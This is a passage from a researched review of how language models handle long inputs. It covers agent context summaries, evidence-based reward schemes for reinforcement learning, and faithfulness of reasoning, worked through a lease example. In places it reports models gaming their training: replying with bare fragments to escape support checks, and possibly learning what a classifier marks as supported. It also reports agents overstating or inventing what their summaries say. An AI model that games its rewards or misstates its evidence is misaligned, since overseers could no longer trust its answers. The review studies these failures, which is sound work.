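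The agent completed 52.9% of search tasks when the summary replaced the first quarter of the run, but only 34.6% when it replaced the first three quarters. For programming tasks, the completion rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A programming agent's changes remain in the code, but a search agent's evidence exists mainly in its context. Chen and colleagues also found that summaries in failed runs often presented tentative evidence as settled. This happened in 56.7% of the runs that ended early and 46.0% of those that used up their actions.

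Deleting old history can do less harm if the agent can look things up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, where truncation remained competitive with summaries at moderate lengths. But Min and Chen, also using AppWorld, got 53.2% accuracy from truncation, 76.8% from summaries and 84.1% from keeping the full history, so the result depends on how much the developer cuts.

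Telling a model that its notes are second-hand does not ensure that it will attribute claims correctly. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) observed coding agents that knew they were working from a summary. Some checked particular claims in it, but they did not track where each claim had come from, and some credited the summary with details it did not contain.

Each time the model writes a summary, Min and Chen's remedy removes any entry for which the classifier finds no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The remedy would not catch every error in the lease example, because the letting agent's summary is a source for "three months".

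A second approach keeps the original text. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to another agent that writes a report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of sampled sentences in summaries of several documents contained an unsupported claim or a faulty citation. Only 3.8% of the passages copied from single documents had lost necessary context. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the report writer copied passages instead of the notes, the share of claims that their cited sources supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with a standard error of about 4 points on each figure, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. For the lease, this would mean storing the words of clause 31.2 next to the note "six months", so that a later step could check the note against the clause.

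## Why does a reward for the final answer teach so little about finding evidence?

Many failures on long inputs begin when a model misses the right passage or settles on the wrong one, and training might reduce these failures. The simplest approach is to reward correct final answers and expect the model to learn to find the right passages because they help it answer correctly. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) argue that this works badly when a question requires several passages. A model that finds only some of them usually still answers wrongly, so it gets no reward for the ones it found. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, contains a mathematical argument and training experiments on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models of late 2026.

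### Choosing passages, then answering

Suppose the tenant asks for the last day she can post her notice. Clause 31.2 requires six months' notice, a later deed has moved the end date to 31 March 2029, and clause 40 treats a posted notice as given three days after posting. She must give notice by 30 September 2028, so she must post it by 27 September. A model that misses any of these three passages will probably give a different date.

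Chen and colleagues divide each document into numbered passages. The model first lists the numbers of the passages it considers necessary, then answers. They write the probability of a list *Z* and an answer *y*, given a document *X* and a question *Q*, as

*π*(*Z*, *y* | *X*, *Q*) = *π*(*Z* | *X*, *Q*) × *π*(*y* | *X*, *Q*, *Z*)

The first factor on the right is the probability of choosing that list, and the second is the probability of giving that answer after choosing it. The argument is about how quickly an outcome reward improves the choice of list.

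They assume that the average reward for the answer depends only on which of the necessary passages, *G*, are on the list:

E[*r* | *Z*] = *μ*₀ + *f*(*Z* ∩ *G*)

Here *μ*₀ is the average reward when the list contains no necessary passages, for instance from lucky guesses, and *f* is the amount that the necessary passages on the list add to that average. With none on the list, *f* is zero, and adding another never lowers it.

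### How the learning signal shrinks

The model gives each passage a score, and a higher score makes it more likely to list that passage. Training raises the score in proportion to how much the average reward would rise as a result. This is the learning signal for the passage. If *p* is the current probability of listing it, the signal is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward when listed − average reward when not listed)

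In effect, training compares the attempts that list the deed with those that don't. If both kinds earn the same reward on average, the model learns nothing about whether to list it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when nearly all or almost none of the attempts list the deed, because there is then little to compare.

Now suppose the model earns 1 if it lists all three passages and 0 otherwise, and that it lists each one independently with probability 0.1. Listing the deed helps only when the model also lists both clauses, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of attempts. The average reward is therefore 0.01 with the deed and 0 without it, and the signal for the deed is 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009.

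If the model instead earned 1 directly for listing the deed, regardless of which other passages it listed, the signal would be 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, a hundred times as large. When a question needs five passages, the other four appear together in 0.0001 of attempts. The answer-only signal then falls to 0.000009, while the direct signal stays at 0.09.

| Passages needed | Chance of listing each | Signal from rewarding the answer | Signal from rewarding the passage |
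|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.000009 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

If the tenant only asks how long the notice period is, one clause is enough, and rewarding the answer works as well as rewarding the passage. The difference between the two rewards is also modest for a model that already lists each necessary passage 80% of the time. The argument therefore applies mainly to questions that need several passages and to models that are still bad at finding them.

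Training makes the problem worse because it uses small samples instead of averages. Chen and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight attempts. If the model lists each of three passages with probability 0.1, only 0.8% of groups would contain an attempt that lists all three, and the model would learn nothing from the other groups. With five passages, about one group in 12,500 would contain a success. The proof leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division makes the credit for a single success in eight about three times as large but has no effect on groups without a success.

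If the model sometimes guesses the right date, more groups will contain different rewards, but the credit goes to whatever passages the lucky attempts listed.

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier, more general result that Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. When the reward for an input varies little across the model's outputs, the learning signal for that input nearly disappears, even if the average reward is far below the best possible.

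### Where the proof is weaker than it looks

The hundredfold gap depends on partial evidence being worthless. If each of the three passages instead added 1/3 to the chance of a correct answer, whatever else was on the list, the answer-only signal would be 0.09 × 1/3 = 0.03, which is still useful. Chen and colleagues' assumption allows this case too, so it does not by itself imply that the signal vanishes. The abstract in the conference's listing of *LongRLVR* calls the signal "exponentially vanishing", which is true of the all-or-nothing example but not of every case the assumption covers.

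A step in the proof also fails when the model's choices depend on one another. The general result is that the signal for a passage is at most

*p*(1 − *p*) × (its largest possible gain) × (the chance that the passages that make it useful are already on the list)

Chen and colleagues say the formula holds even if listing one passage affects the chance of listing another. But suppose the model lists all three passages with probability 0.1 and otherwise nearly always lists none. The average reward is then close to 1 when the model lists the deed and 0 when it doesn't, so the signal is about 0.09. The formula gives a maximum of 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, which is ten times too low.

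A real model writes its list one number at a time, so each choice can depend on the ones before it. The deed probably mentions clause 31.2, so a model that has found one could look for the other. In the all-or-nothing case, a low chance of finding everything at once weakens the signal, but that chance can be much higher than a calculation that treats the choices as independent would suggest.

### Adding a reward for the right passages

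Chen and colleagues added an evidence reward, which compares the model's list with a reference list of necessary passages. *Recall* is the share of the necessary passages that the model listed. Rewarding recall alone would teach the model to list everything, since a list of all 64 passages in a document always has perfect recall. They therefore also used *precision*, the share of the listed passages that are necessary, and combined the two in an F-score:

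*F* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

They set *β* to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision, so leaving out a necessary passage lowers the score more than adding a few unnecessary ones. When a question needs three passages, listing two of them and nothing else scores 0.71, while listing all three and three unnecessary ones scores 0.83. Listing all 64 passages scores only 0.20.

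The evidence reward depends partly on whether the answer is correct. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

*r* + 0.1*F* + 0.9*rF*

| Attempt at the tenant's question | *F* | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all three passages and gives the right date | 1 | 2 |
| Lists none of them and guesses the right date | 0 | 1 |
| Lists all three but miscounts the days | 1 | 0.1 |
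| Lists two of the three and gives the wrong date | 0.71 | 0.07 |

The 0.1*F* term lets the model learn before it can answer correctly, and the last term stops it from perfecting its lists without using them to answer. A correct guess now earns half as much as a correct answer with the right passages, but still ten times as much as an attempt that found all the evidence and answered incorrectly.

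The small weight in 0.1*F* also makes the practical advantage smaller than the hundredfold gap in the proof, which uses a simpler reward. If the model lists no unnecessary passages, this term gives a signal of about 0.0034 in the three-passage example, nearly four times the answer-only signal. In the five-passage example, the signal is about 0.0021, roughly 230 times the answer-only signal.

### The training experiment

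To train with this reward, Chen and colleagues needed questions with known evidence. They collected books, scientific papers and computer code of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and split each document into 64 passages. Software grouped passages on similar topics. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then wrote questions and answers from selected groups and identified the passages that each answer required. The same model rated the questions and answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the best question for each document if its rating was at least 9, which left 46,000 questions.

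Because one model wrote, labelled and rated everything, its mistakes could pass into the reward. In the paper's example, the question is why the Mehrikans, a people in the novel *The Last American*, die out despite winning a sea battle. The reference list has four passages. One describes the greed that caused the war, another the victory, and a third the harsh climate, nervous diseases and falling population. The fourth also mentions the climate, but adds nothing the answer needs beyond what is in the third. A model that listed only the first three would have all the evidence it needed and still score 0.79.

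The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-1M and Qwen2.5-14B-1M for one pass through the data. For comparison, they trained the same models with an outcome reward alone and, separately, with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The table shows average accuracy on RULER-QA, the question-answering part of RULER, at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Supervised training | Outcome reward only | LongRLVR |
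|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 62.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.2 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |

Models trained with LongRLVR scored 11.8 to 15.7 points higher than models trained with the outcome reward alone. They also scored 3.8 to 6.7 points higher on LongBench v2 and 3.6 to 10.0 points higher on LongReason, both multiple-choice tests. The improvement extended to inputs twice as long as any in training. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen 7B scored 58.5 before training, 57.8 after outcome-only training and 77.0 after LongRLVR.

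The abstract gives the 14B model's improvement on RULER-QA as 73.17 to 88.90, where 73.17 is the score after outcome-only training. The original model scored 75.20, so training with LongRLVR raised its score by 13.7 points. The 15.7-point difference between the abstract's two figures is LongRLVR's advantage over outcome-only training.

Outcome-only training helped two of the three models on RULER-QA. Llama gained 5.0 points, compared with 17.6 from LongRLVR, and Qwen 7B gained 1.9, compared with 13.7. Qwen 14B lost 2.0 points and also declined slightly on the other two tests, but supervised training on the same questions lowered its scores on all three tests by more. The questions or the training setup may have harmed this model regardless of the reward, so its decline is weak evidence against outcome rewards in particular.

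### Rewarding evidence without answers

In another experiment with Qwen 7B, Chen and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately. With the outcome reward alone, both the recall of the model's lists and its answers soon stopped improving. This plateau would follow from the argument, but it could also have other causes.

With the evidence reward alone, recall rose to a high level, and the model's score on LongBench v2 improved quickly at first but later declined. The model was learning which passages to list, but the reward did not require it to reason correctly from them. Only the combined reward kept improving both the lists and the answers.

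The researchers tried different weights for the unconditional term, and 0.1 worked best. At 0, the model received no reward for good evidence when its answer was wrong, so it had too little to learn from early in training. At 1, the evidence reward no longer depended on the answer, and results were also worse. A *β* of 2 worked best. Lower values led models to leave out necessary passages, and higher values led them to list too many irrelevant ones.

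### When outcome rewards do work

Outcome-based training has succeeded on long inputs elsewhere, which rules out the strongest version of the argument, that such training cannot work. *QwenLong-L1* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained two models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which already wrote reasoning traces, on about 1,600 questions about documents of up to 60,000 tokens. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly or a small judge model rated the two equivalent, and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for finding evidence.

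Before reinforcement learning, the models had supervised training on 5,300 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On seven question-answering tests, the 14B model's average rose from 64.2 to 65.0 with supervised training and then to 68.3 with reinforcement learning. The 32B model's rose from 65.6 to 68.7 and then to 70.7. Reinforcement learning added 3.3 points for the 14B model and 2.0 for the 32B model, and most of the 32B model's total gain came from supervised training.

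In one of the paper's examples, a company issued $300 million of notes at 8% interest, and the task is to add the cost of the offering to the first year's interest. The discount and expenses come to $8.4 million and the interest is $24 million, for a total of $32.4 million. A sentence about when interest payments begin led the original 14B model to miscalculate the first year's interest. The fully trained model was distracted too, but it checked its work and reached the right answer.

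Wan and colleagues also used a model to count phrases such as "Let me look through the provided text to find" in the traces. These phrases became more common as scores rose during reinforcement learning. But supervised training also made them more common without a matching improvement in answers, so they are poor evidence that a model is relying on the document.

These results are compatible with the shrinking signal, because both models could probably find much of the evidence from the start. Their training inputs averaged only about 11,400 tokens. Wan and colleagues also found that training on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens before moving to longer ones worked better than using all lengths at once. Supervised training beforehand helped as well. Razin and colleagues had found that, on some datasets, a supervised warm-up on 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the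 reward it reached after a warm-up on all of them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, achieved much larger gains while rewarding only the final answer. They hid each of 7,500 training questions in about 16,000 tokens of documents, at the end of a chain of random identifiers. The model had to find the first identifier and follow the chain to the question. Other chains led to decoy questions. The rest of the training data consisted of ordinary questions about long documents, retrieval exercises and short mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 48.9% to 72.4% for a 7B model and from 53.1% to 74.2% for a 14B model.

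Three of the five test sets came from the same sources as the training questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of those sources. But the 7B model also improved on the other two, from 44.5% to 58.4% on questions about stories and from 46.0% to 63.6% on questions about scientific papers. Its score on RULER at 128,000 tokens rose from 69.4 to 76.8, although the training data included about 1,000 exercises modelled on that test.

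A hidden question is close to all-or-nothing, because a model that loses the chain never finds the question it has to answer. An outcome reward can still teach the model something because each identifier points to the next. A model that follows each link correctly 90% of the time will complete a five-link chain 59% of the time. If it had to find every link independently, the reward would teach it almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also made early success more likely. They removed questions that a larger model always or never answered correctly in eight attempts, and started the 7B model on questions without hidden chains.

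Theory also suggests that easy questions matter. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple model that had to follow a chain of linked points to its end. They proved that an outcome reward teaches the model to follow the chain efficiently if enough of the training examples start near the end. Without such examples, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on systems of equations. It solved 52.9% of hard problems after training only on hard ones, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties. These problems require reasoning steps rather than document searches, but in both cases a model that never succeeds has no reward to learn from.

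Some of LongRLVR's advantage over outcome-only training could come from a choice of data that suited it better. Before training each model in *LongRLVR*, Chen and colleagues removed the questions it could already answer well, which raised LongRLVR's score on LongBench v2 from 35.6 to 38.6. They did not report the same test for outcome-only training, which may depend more on easy questions. Removing easy questions is not always harmful, however, since a model learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

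Later evidence rewards have also beaten outcome rewards alone, but by smaller margins. In *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026), adding a plain F-score for listed evidence raised scores by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The more elaborate reward in *CoEM* (2026) raised scores by 4.5 and 5.6 points on two tests.

### Correct searches with wrong answers

An outcome reward can also fail by penalizing a good search. Peng, Shen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, trace this failure to attempts that are mostly right but go wrong at the last step. GRPO penalizes the correct search in these attempts along with the final mistake.

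*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) reports evidence that this problem is worse with documents. Its developers compared the wording of a model's correct and incorrect responses to the same problems. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 45 for questions about financial reports and 28 for competition mathematics. Incorrect responses about documents therefore probably contain more steps that deserve credit. Ordinary GRPO raised a 4B model's average score from 52.8 to 56.1, and holding back some of the penalties for incorrect responses raised it further, to 59.4. Neither method used an evidence reward.

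Penalties for good searches and the shrinking signal are different problems, but both can occur in the same training run. Under the assumption in *LongRLVR*, adding a necessary passage to a list never makes a correct answer less likely if the rest of the list stays the same. So when the model chooses passages independently, the penalties cannot outweigh the credit on average. But with only eight attempts per question, a single update can easily push the model away from the right passage. Partial credit for evidence would help with both problems.

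Outcome-only training can even make retrieval worse while improving other skills. In *InfoMem* (2026), it raised a model's scores on three long-input tests but lowered its score on a version of MRCR with eight similar requests.

### Listing a passage and using it

The proof concerns a model that must list passages before it answers. Most models have no such step. They attend to many parts of the input at once, to different degrees, and can use a passage without naming it. An outcome reward could strengthen this unlisted use of passages even if it did little to improve an explicit list. The recall scores in *LongRLVR* would not show this, but better answers might.

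Even in *LongRLVR*, the model still has the whole document in its context when it answers. It can use clause 40 to work out the posting date without listing that clause, and then the reward for the answer no longer depends only on the list. It can also list clause 40 and then ignore it. A list that matches the reference therefore doesn't show that the answer came from the listed passages, just as an accurate citation doesn't show that the model used its source.

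The higher accuracy is some evidence that the models used the passages they listed, since learning only to name passages would not by itself produce more correct answers. Changing the date in the deed and asking again would test this directly. Another test would be to delete every passage the model had not listed and ask again. If the model could no longer work out the date, it had probably been relying on something outside its list.

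## Do rewards for using the right evidence work?

LongRLVR rewards a model for listing the passages that an answer needs. Other evidence rewards score the words a model copies, the quality of its quotations, how much each passage helps a second model, or whether an entailment model classifies the reasoning as supported. Another approach changes the training questions so that a model must read the passage to answer them. Most of these methods improve accuracy by a few points over an outcome reward alone. It is less clear whether they make answers better supported, because few of the papers test for it.

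### Copying from the input

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) began *Copy Less, Ground More* by measuring how much reasoning models copy from the input into their traces. Their measure, overlap, is the share of runs of *n* consecutive tokens in the trace that also occur in the input. The test problems came from GSM-Infinite, which scatters the facts needed for an arithmetic problem among many irrelevant numerical statements.

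All seven models copied more as the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. For runs of three tokens, overlap with the input rose from 41.5% to 70.8% in Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% in Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least. Short runs can match by coincidence, but at 64,000 tokens more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-token runs came from the input.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong more often when it copied heavily from its input. When less than 40% of the ten-token runs in a trace came from the input, it answered 55% to 64% of problems correctly. Between 40% and 60%, it answered 11% correctly, and above 60% it got all 16 problems wrong. By the paper's counts, only about 12% of traces had this much copying, and they account for about a quarter of the wrong answers. The pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps, but copying could still be a symptom, since a model may start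 to copy after its reasoning has already failed.

GSM-Infinite labels the facts each problem needs, so the researchers could also check whether models copied text from the evidence or from distractors. Correct answers took a larger share of their copied text from the evidence, and a smaller share from distractors, than incorrect answers did. Five of the six other models showed the same pattern. The exception was Claude, which copied too little for the comparison to be very informative.

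Their reward, GEAR, builds on this difference:

*R* = *r* + 0.1*E* − 0.3*D*

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *E* is the share of three-token runs in the trace that occur in the evidence, and *D* is the share that occur only in the rest of the input. Suppose the model correctly answers "six months", and 30% of the runs in its trace come from clause 31.2 and 5% from other clauses. The reward is 1 + 0.03 − 0.015 = 1.015. A correct guess that copies nothing gets 1, and a correct answer with 60% of its runs from irrelevant clauses gets 0.82. GEAR therefore discourages irrelevant copying much more than it discourages guessing.

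Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems with inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table shows average scores on five other benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + 0.1*E* | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| 27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| 35B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |

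The outcome reward produced most of the improvement, and GEAR added 2.1 to 4.6 points. Rewarding overlap with the evidence without penalizing other copying was worse than the outcome reward alone. It led the 35B model to copy more and write traces twice as long on RULER. The penalty without the evidence reward also lowered scores.

The 35B model's overlap with the input on RULER was 27.0% with GEAR, compared with 35.7% with the outcome reward. The model therefore copied less, but the researchers did not report how much of the remaining overlap came from evidence and how much from distractors, so the result doesn't show whether it got better at choosing evidence over distractors.

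Copying the right words is also different from making a supported claim. "The landlord must give the tenant at least six months' written notice" repeats much of clause 31.2 but swaps the parties. "She has to tell them half a year ahead" is supported but shares almost no wording with the clause.

The evidence labels also have a weakness. For ordinary documents, software picked one to three short passages at random and a model wrote a question about them. The question stayed in the training data if a model could answer it from those passages alone. This check shows that the passages are enough to answer the question, but not that the rest of the document is irrelevant. If a covering letter gave the same notice period in different words, GEAR would penalize the model for quoting the letter.

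### Scoring the quotations

*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EAPO, a method that requires the model to quote its evidence before reasoning from it and rewards good quotations.

Guan and colleagues first tested how much ideal evidence would help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the correct answers, picked out the evidence for a set of MuSiQue questions. With this evidence, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 63.0%, compared with 45.0% in the ordinary test. The researchers conclude that finding evidence is the decisive bottleneck. The 18-point gap shows that finding evidence matters a great deal, but Qwen still got 37% of the questions wrong. Because Gemini had the answers, it may also have chosen sentences that gave them away.

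Guan and colleagues also found that choosing the best of several lines of reasoning did not help. But once the quotations were fixed, the lines were essentially the same in 96.5% of cases, so there was little to choose between.

During training, the model makes six attempts at each question. A reward model reads the quotations from all six together and scores each attempt's evidence from 1 to 5. Software then rescales these scores to between 0 and 1 within the group. The total reward is

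*R* = 0.1*f* + 0.3*e* + 0.6*r*

where *f* is 1 if the output has the required format, *e* is the rescaled evidence score, and *r* is 1 for a correct answer. A correct guess with the worst quotations in the group earns 0.7, and a wrong answer with the best quotations earns 0.4. LongRLVR gives good evidence much less credit when the answer is wrong.

A fixed reward model might become less useful as the trained model improves, so the researchers updated it every 20 steps. They trained it on examples in which high-scoring evidence came with a correct answer or low-scoring evidence with a wrong one. Over 60 steps, its accuracy at picking the best of six sets of quotations rose from 69.0% to 74.0%. With a fixed reward model, the trained model's accuracy levelled off after about 50 steps.

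But this selection leaves out examples with good evidence and a wrong answer, such as when the model quotes clause 31.2 and then miscounts the days. It also leaves out lucky guesses with poor quotations. The reward model could therefore learn to predict whether the answer is correct instead of whether the evidence supports it.

Three models of 14 to 30 billion parameters scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher, averaged over eight sets of questions, when trained with EAPO than when trained with the outcome reward. Raising the weight of the evidence score from 0.3 to 0.5 eliminated the gain in the one model tested.

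Guan and colleagues also had three annotators judge whether the models' quotations alone were enough to derive the answer. They sampled 100 questions that both the EAPO model and the outcome-trained model had answered correctly, and the annotators did not know which model had produced which output. On average, the annotators found the quotations sufficient for 97.3% of the EAPO model's answers and 92.6% of the outcome-trained model's. A difference of about five questions in 100 could be chance. The check also leaves out every question that either model got wrong, where poor evidence is probably more common.

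### Measuring what each passage adds

MAVEN, the method of Gao and Marttinen, has the model keep a list of evidence that it can edit. The model can add a passage, link two passages by explaining how they work together, or drop a passage that proves misleading. A small model called the verifier, which training leaves unchanged, then measures how useful the list is. It reads only the question and the list, and software records how probable it finds the reference answer. The value of a list is

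*V* = (*ℓ*₀ − *ℓ*) / *ℓ*₀

where *ℓ* is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens given the list, and *ℓ*₀ is the same quantity for an empty list. (The paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose the tenant asks for the last day she can give notice, which depends on clause 31.2 and the later deed. The probabilities below are invented, and the date counts as one token for simplicity.

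| Evidence list | Probability of the right date | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.05 | 0 |
| Clause 31.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Clause 31.2 and the deed | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Clause 31.2, the deed and the agent's mistaken summary | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The model is rewarded for dropping the agent's summary, which raises the value by about 0.23. If it adds clause 31.2 first, the value rises by only 0.23, although the answer depends on that clause. Gao and Marttinen therefore give a passage further credit based on how much the value of the final list would fall without it. A link between two passages also gets credit when they have a higher value together than separately.

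They also removed training questions that a single passage could nearly answer, meaning that one passage alone had more than 80% of the value of the full evidence. A question about the length of the notice period would be removed, because clause 31.2 is enough to answer it.

On LongBench v2, three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters scored 4.6 to 5.3 points higher when trained with MAVEN than with the outcome reward. They also scored 3.2 to 4.0 points higher than with a version that allowed the same edits but rewarded only the final list and the answer. On 150 separate questions with labelled evidence, one MAVEN-trained model's final lists covered more than 85% of the evidence. When trained without the reward for dropping passages, that model kept more distractors.

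The verifier measures whether a passage makes the right answer more probable, but a passage can do that without supporting the answer. For example, a letter arranging a lift inspection for 30 September 2028 could make that date more probable as the answer to a question about the last day for notice, although the letter is no evidence for that answer. Gao and Marttinen themselves warn that the model's record of its edits is not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation.

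### Rewarding support directly

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used an entailment model to compute part of the reward. The entailment model compares the trained model's written reasoning with one section of the source at a time. Each section's score is the probability that it entails the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts it. The reward uses the score furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, and gives support twice the weight of correctness.

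The main test was in cardiac diagnosis. Each model read an intensive-care patient's notes and gave five ranked diagnoses with reasons. The researchers trained the models on 3,700 cases and tested them on 1,000. The table shows the F1 score for the top three diagnoses and their average support score, on a scale from −100 to 100. Both kinds of training also rewarded the model for using the required format, with the same weight as correctness.

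| Model and measure | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and support rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, F1 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3B, support | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 4B, F1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4B, support | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 12B, F1 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 12B, support | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Rewarding correctness alone improved support in all three models. Rewarding both correctness and support improved support much more, but F1 was about 3 to 5 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. The paper reports that support improved without a loss of accuracy, which is true only compared with the untrained models.

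The support scores come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so a model could raise them by learning what that classifier marks as supported. To check for this, Tamo and colleagues rescored the cardiac results with a different entailment classifier. Support still improved in all five trained models, but by less. The largest increase in the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported was 16.0 points, down from 29.8 with the original classifier. The second classifier was not trained on medical data, which may explain some of the difference.

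The classifier can also give a high support score to reasoning that doesn't justify the diagnosis. For example, the notes may directly support the statement "The patient is short of breath and has swollen ankles", but these symptoms don't establish heart failure. A model could therefore score well by restating the notes and then guessing the diagnosis.

For law, the researchers used multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, each with a legal passage that supports the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, and the share of its correct answers that the classifier found supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The paper says the test set has 173 questions, but its percentages match a total of 117. With 117 questions, the number of supported answers rose from 22 of 67 correct answers to 48 of 71. The change is large, but the test is small and no second classifier checked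 the result.

### Questions that depend on the passage

CANOE, a method from Si, Zhao and colleagues' 2025 preprint *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, needs no evidence labels. The researchers had GPT-4o write 10,000 short passages and questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. According to the preprint's appendices, half of the passages replace the real fact with a false one. The correct answer is whatever the passage states. In the tenant's case, this would be like training on leases with altered notice periods, so a model that always guessed "six months" would often be wrong.

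Training with an ordinary outcome reward on these questions taught the model to copy fragments from the passage even when the task called for a full response. Asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club, it replied "Comedy clubs." A fragment like this contains almost nothing that could be unsupported, so the researchers considered the support scores meaningless.

To prevent this, Si and colleagues had the model write a long answer as well as a short one. They then replaced the passage with the long answer and asked the question again. If the model could still give the correct short answer, the long answer earned a reward. This keeps the long answer informative but does not check every claim in it. If the question were about the notice period, "The lease requires six months' notice, and the landlord must reply within 14 days" would earn the full reward even if the lease had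 no rule about replies.

The researchers checked responses with MiniCheck, a classifier not used in the reward, and counted a response as supported only if MiniCheck found no unsupported statement in it. For Llama-3-8B, the share of supported responses rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for summaries, from 77.1% to 84.4% for simplified texts, and from 58.5% to 64.9% for long answers to questions. Replacing the false facts in the training data with true ones reduced the average gain, which suggests the altered passages helped.

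### Do the answers depend on the evidence?

The accuracy figures in the table below come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | What it rewards besides correct answers | Where the evidence signal comes from | Accuracy compared with an outcome reward | Test of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | Copying from evidence instead of distractors | Passages chosen before a model wrote the question, or software-generated puzzles | +2.1 to +4.6 points | None |
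| EAPO | Good quotations | A reward model updated during training | +1.2 to +3.9 | People checked 100 questions |
| MAVEN | Useful changes to an evidence list | A fixed verifier that scores the reference answer | +4.6 to +5.3 | Only whether lists contained the labelled evidence |
| EvidenceRL | Reasoning that the source entails | An entailment model | −4.9 to −2.9 | Entailment models |
| CANOE | Long answers that lead to the correct short answer | Synthetic passages, half with false facts | +7.2 on short answers | A separate classifier |

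To show that a trained model uses its evidence, researchers have to remove or change that evidence and ask the question again. The papers on GEAR, EAPO and EvidenceRL report no such test. Gao and Marttinen remove passages, but only to see how the verifier's score changes, so their trained model may still rely on passages it never listed.

Si and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model uses the passage it is given. Two of their test sets contain the same 1,500 questions, one with true passages and the other with altered ones. After training, Llama-3-8B matched the reference answer exactly for 82.7% of the questions with true passages and 73.5% with altered ones. It must therefore have answered both versions correctly for at least 56.2% of the questions (82.7 + 73.5 − 100). For those questions, its answer changed when the passage changed, which is strong evidence that it used the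 passage.

They also asked questions with no passage, to check that training had not damaged the model's general knowledge. The model was supposed to answer from memory, so the test does not show whether it would decline to answer when asked to rely on a document that lacks the answer.

Training on CANOE's questions could even make this problem worse, because every training passage contains an answer. The researchers tested only on the altered-facts section of the FaithEval benchmark, not on its section of unanswerable questions. Some of their other tests include retrieved passages that lack the answer, but a model that gives the reference answer from memory still gets credit. These tests therefore do not measure whether the model would tell the tenant that the pages on rent and repairs give no notice period.

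Following the passage isn't always right, either. A model trained to accept false facts from a passage might accept the incorrect three months in the letting agent's summary.

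## What happens to the reasoning steps when only the answer is rewarded?

An outcome reward ignores everything a model writes before its answer. Someone checking the tenant's answer would want the lease to support each step of the reasoning trace. They would also want the trace to be process-faithful, meaning it shows how the model actually reached its answer. Training could harm either property without harming the other, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. Their training experiments used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models of late 2026.

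### Searching, thinking and answering

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined three links in a search agent's work:

- **Thought to query.** After thinking "I need the clause on ending the lease", the agent should search for that clause.
- **Retrieved text to thought.** After the search returns clause 31.2, the next thought should draw on it, for example by noting the six-month period.
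- **Thought to answer.** The answer "six months" should follow from the last thought.

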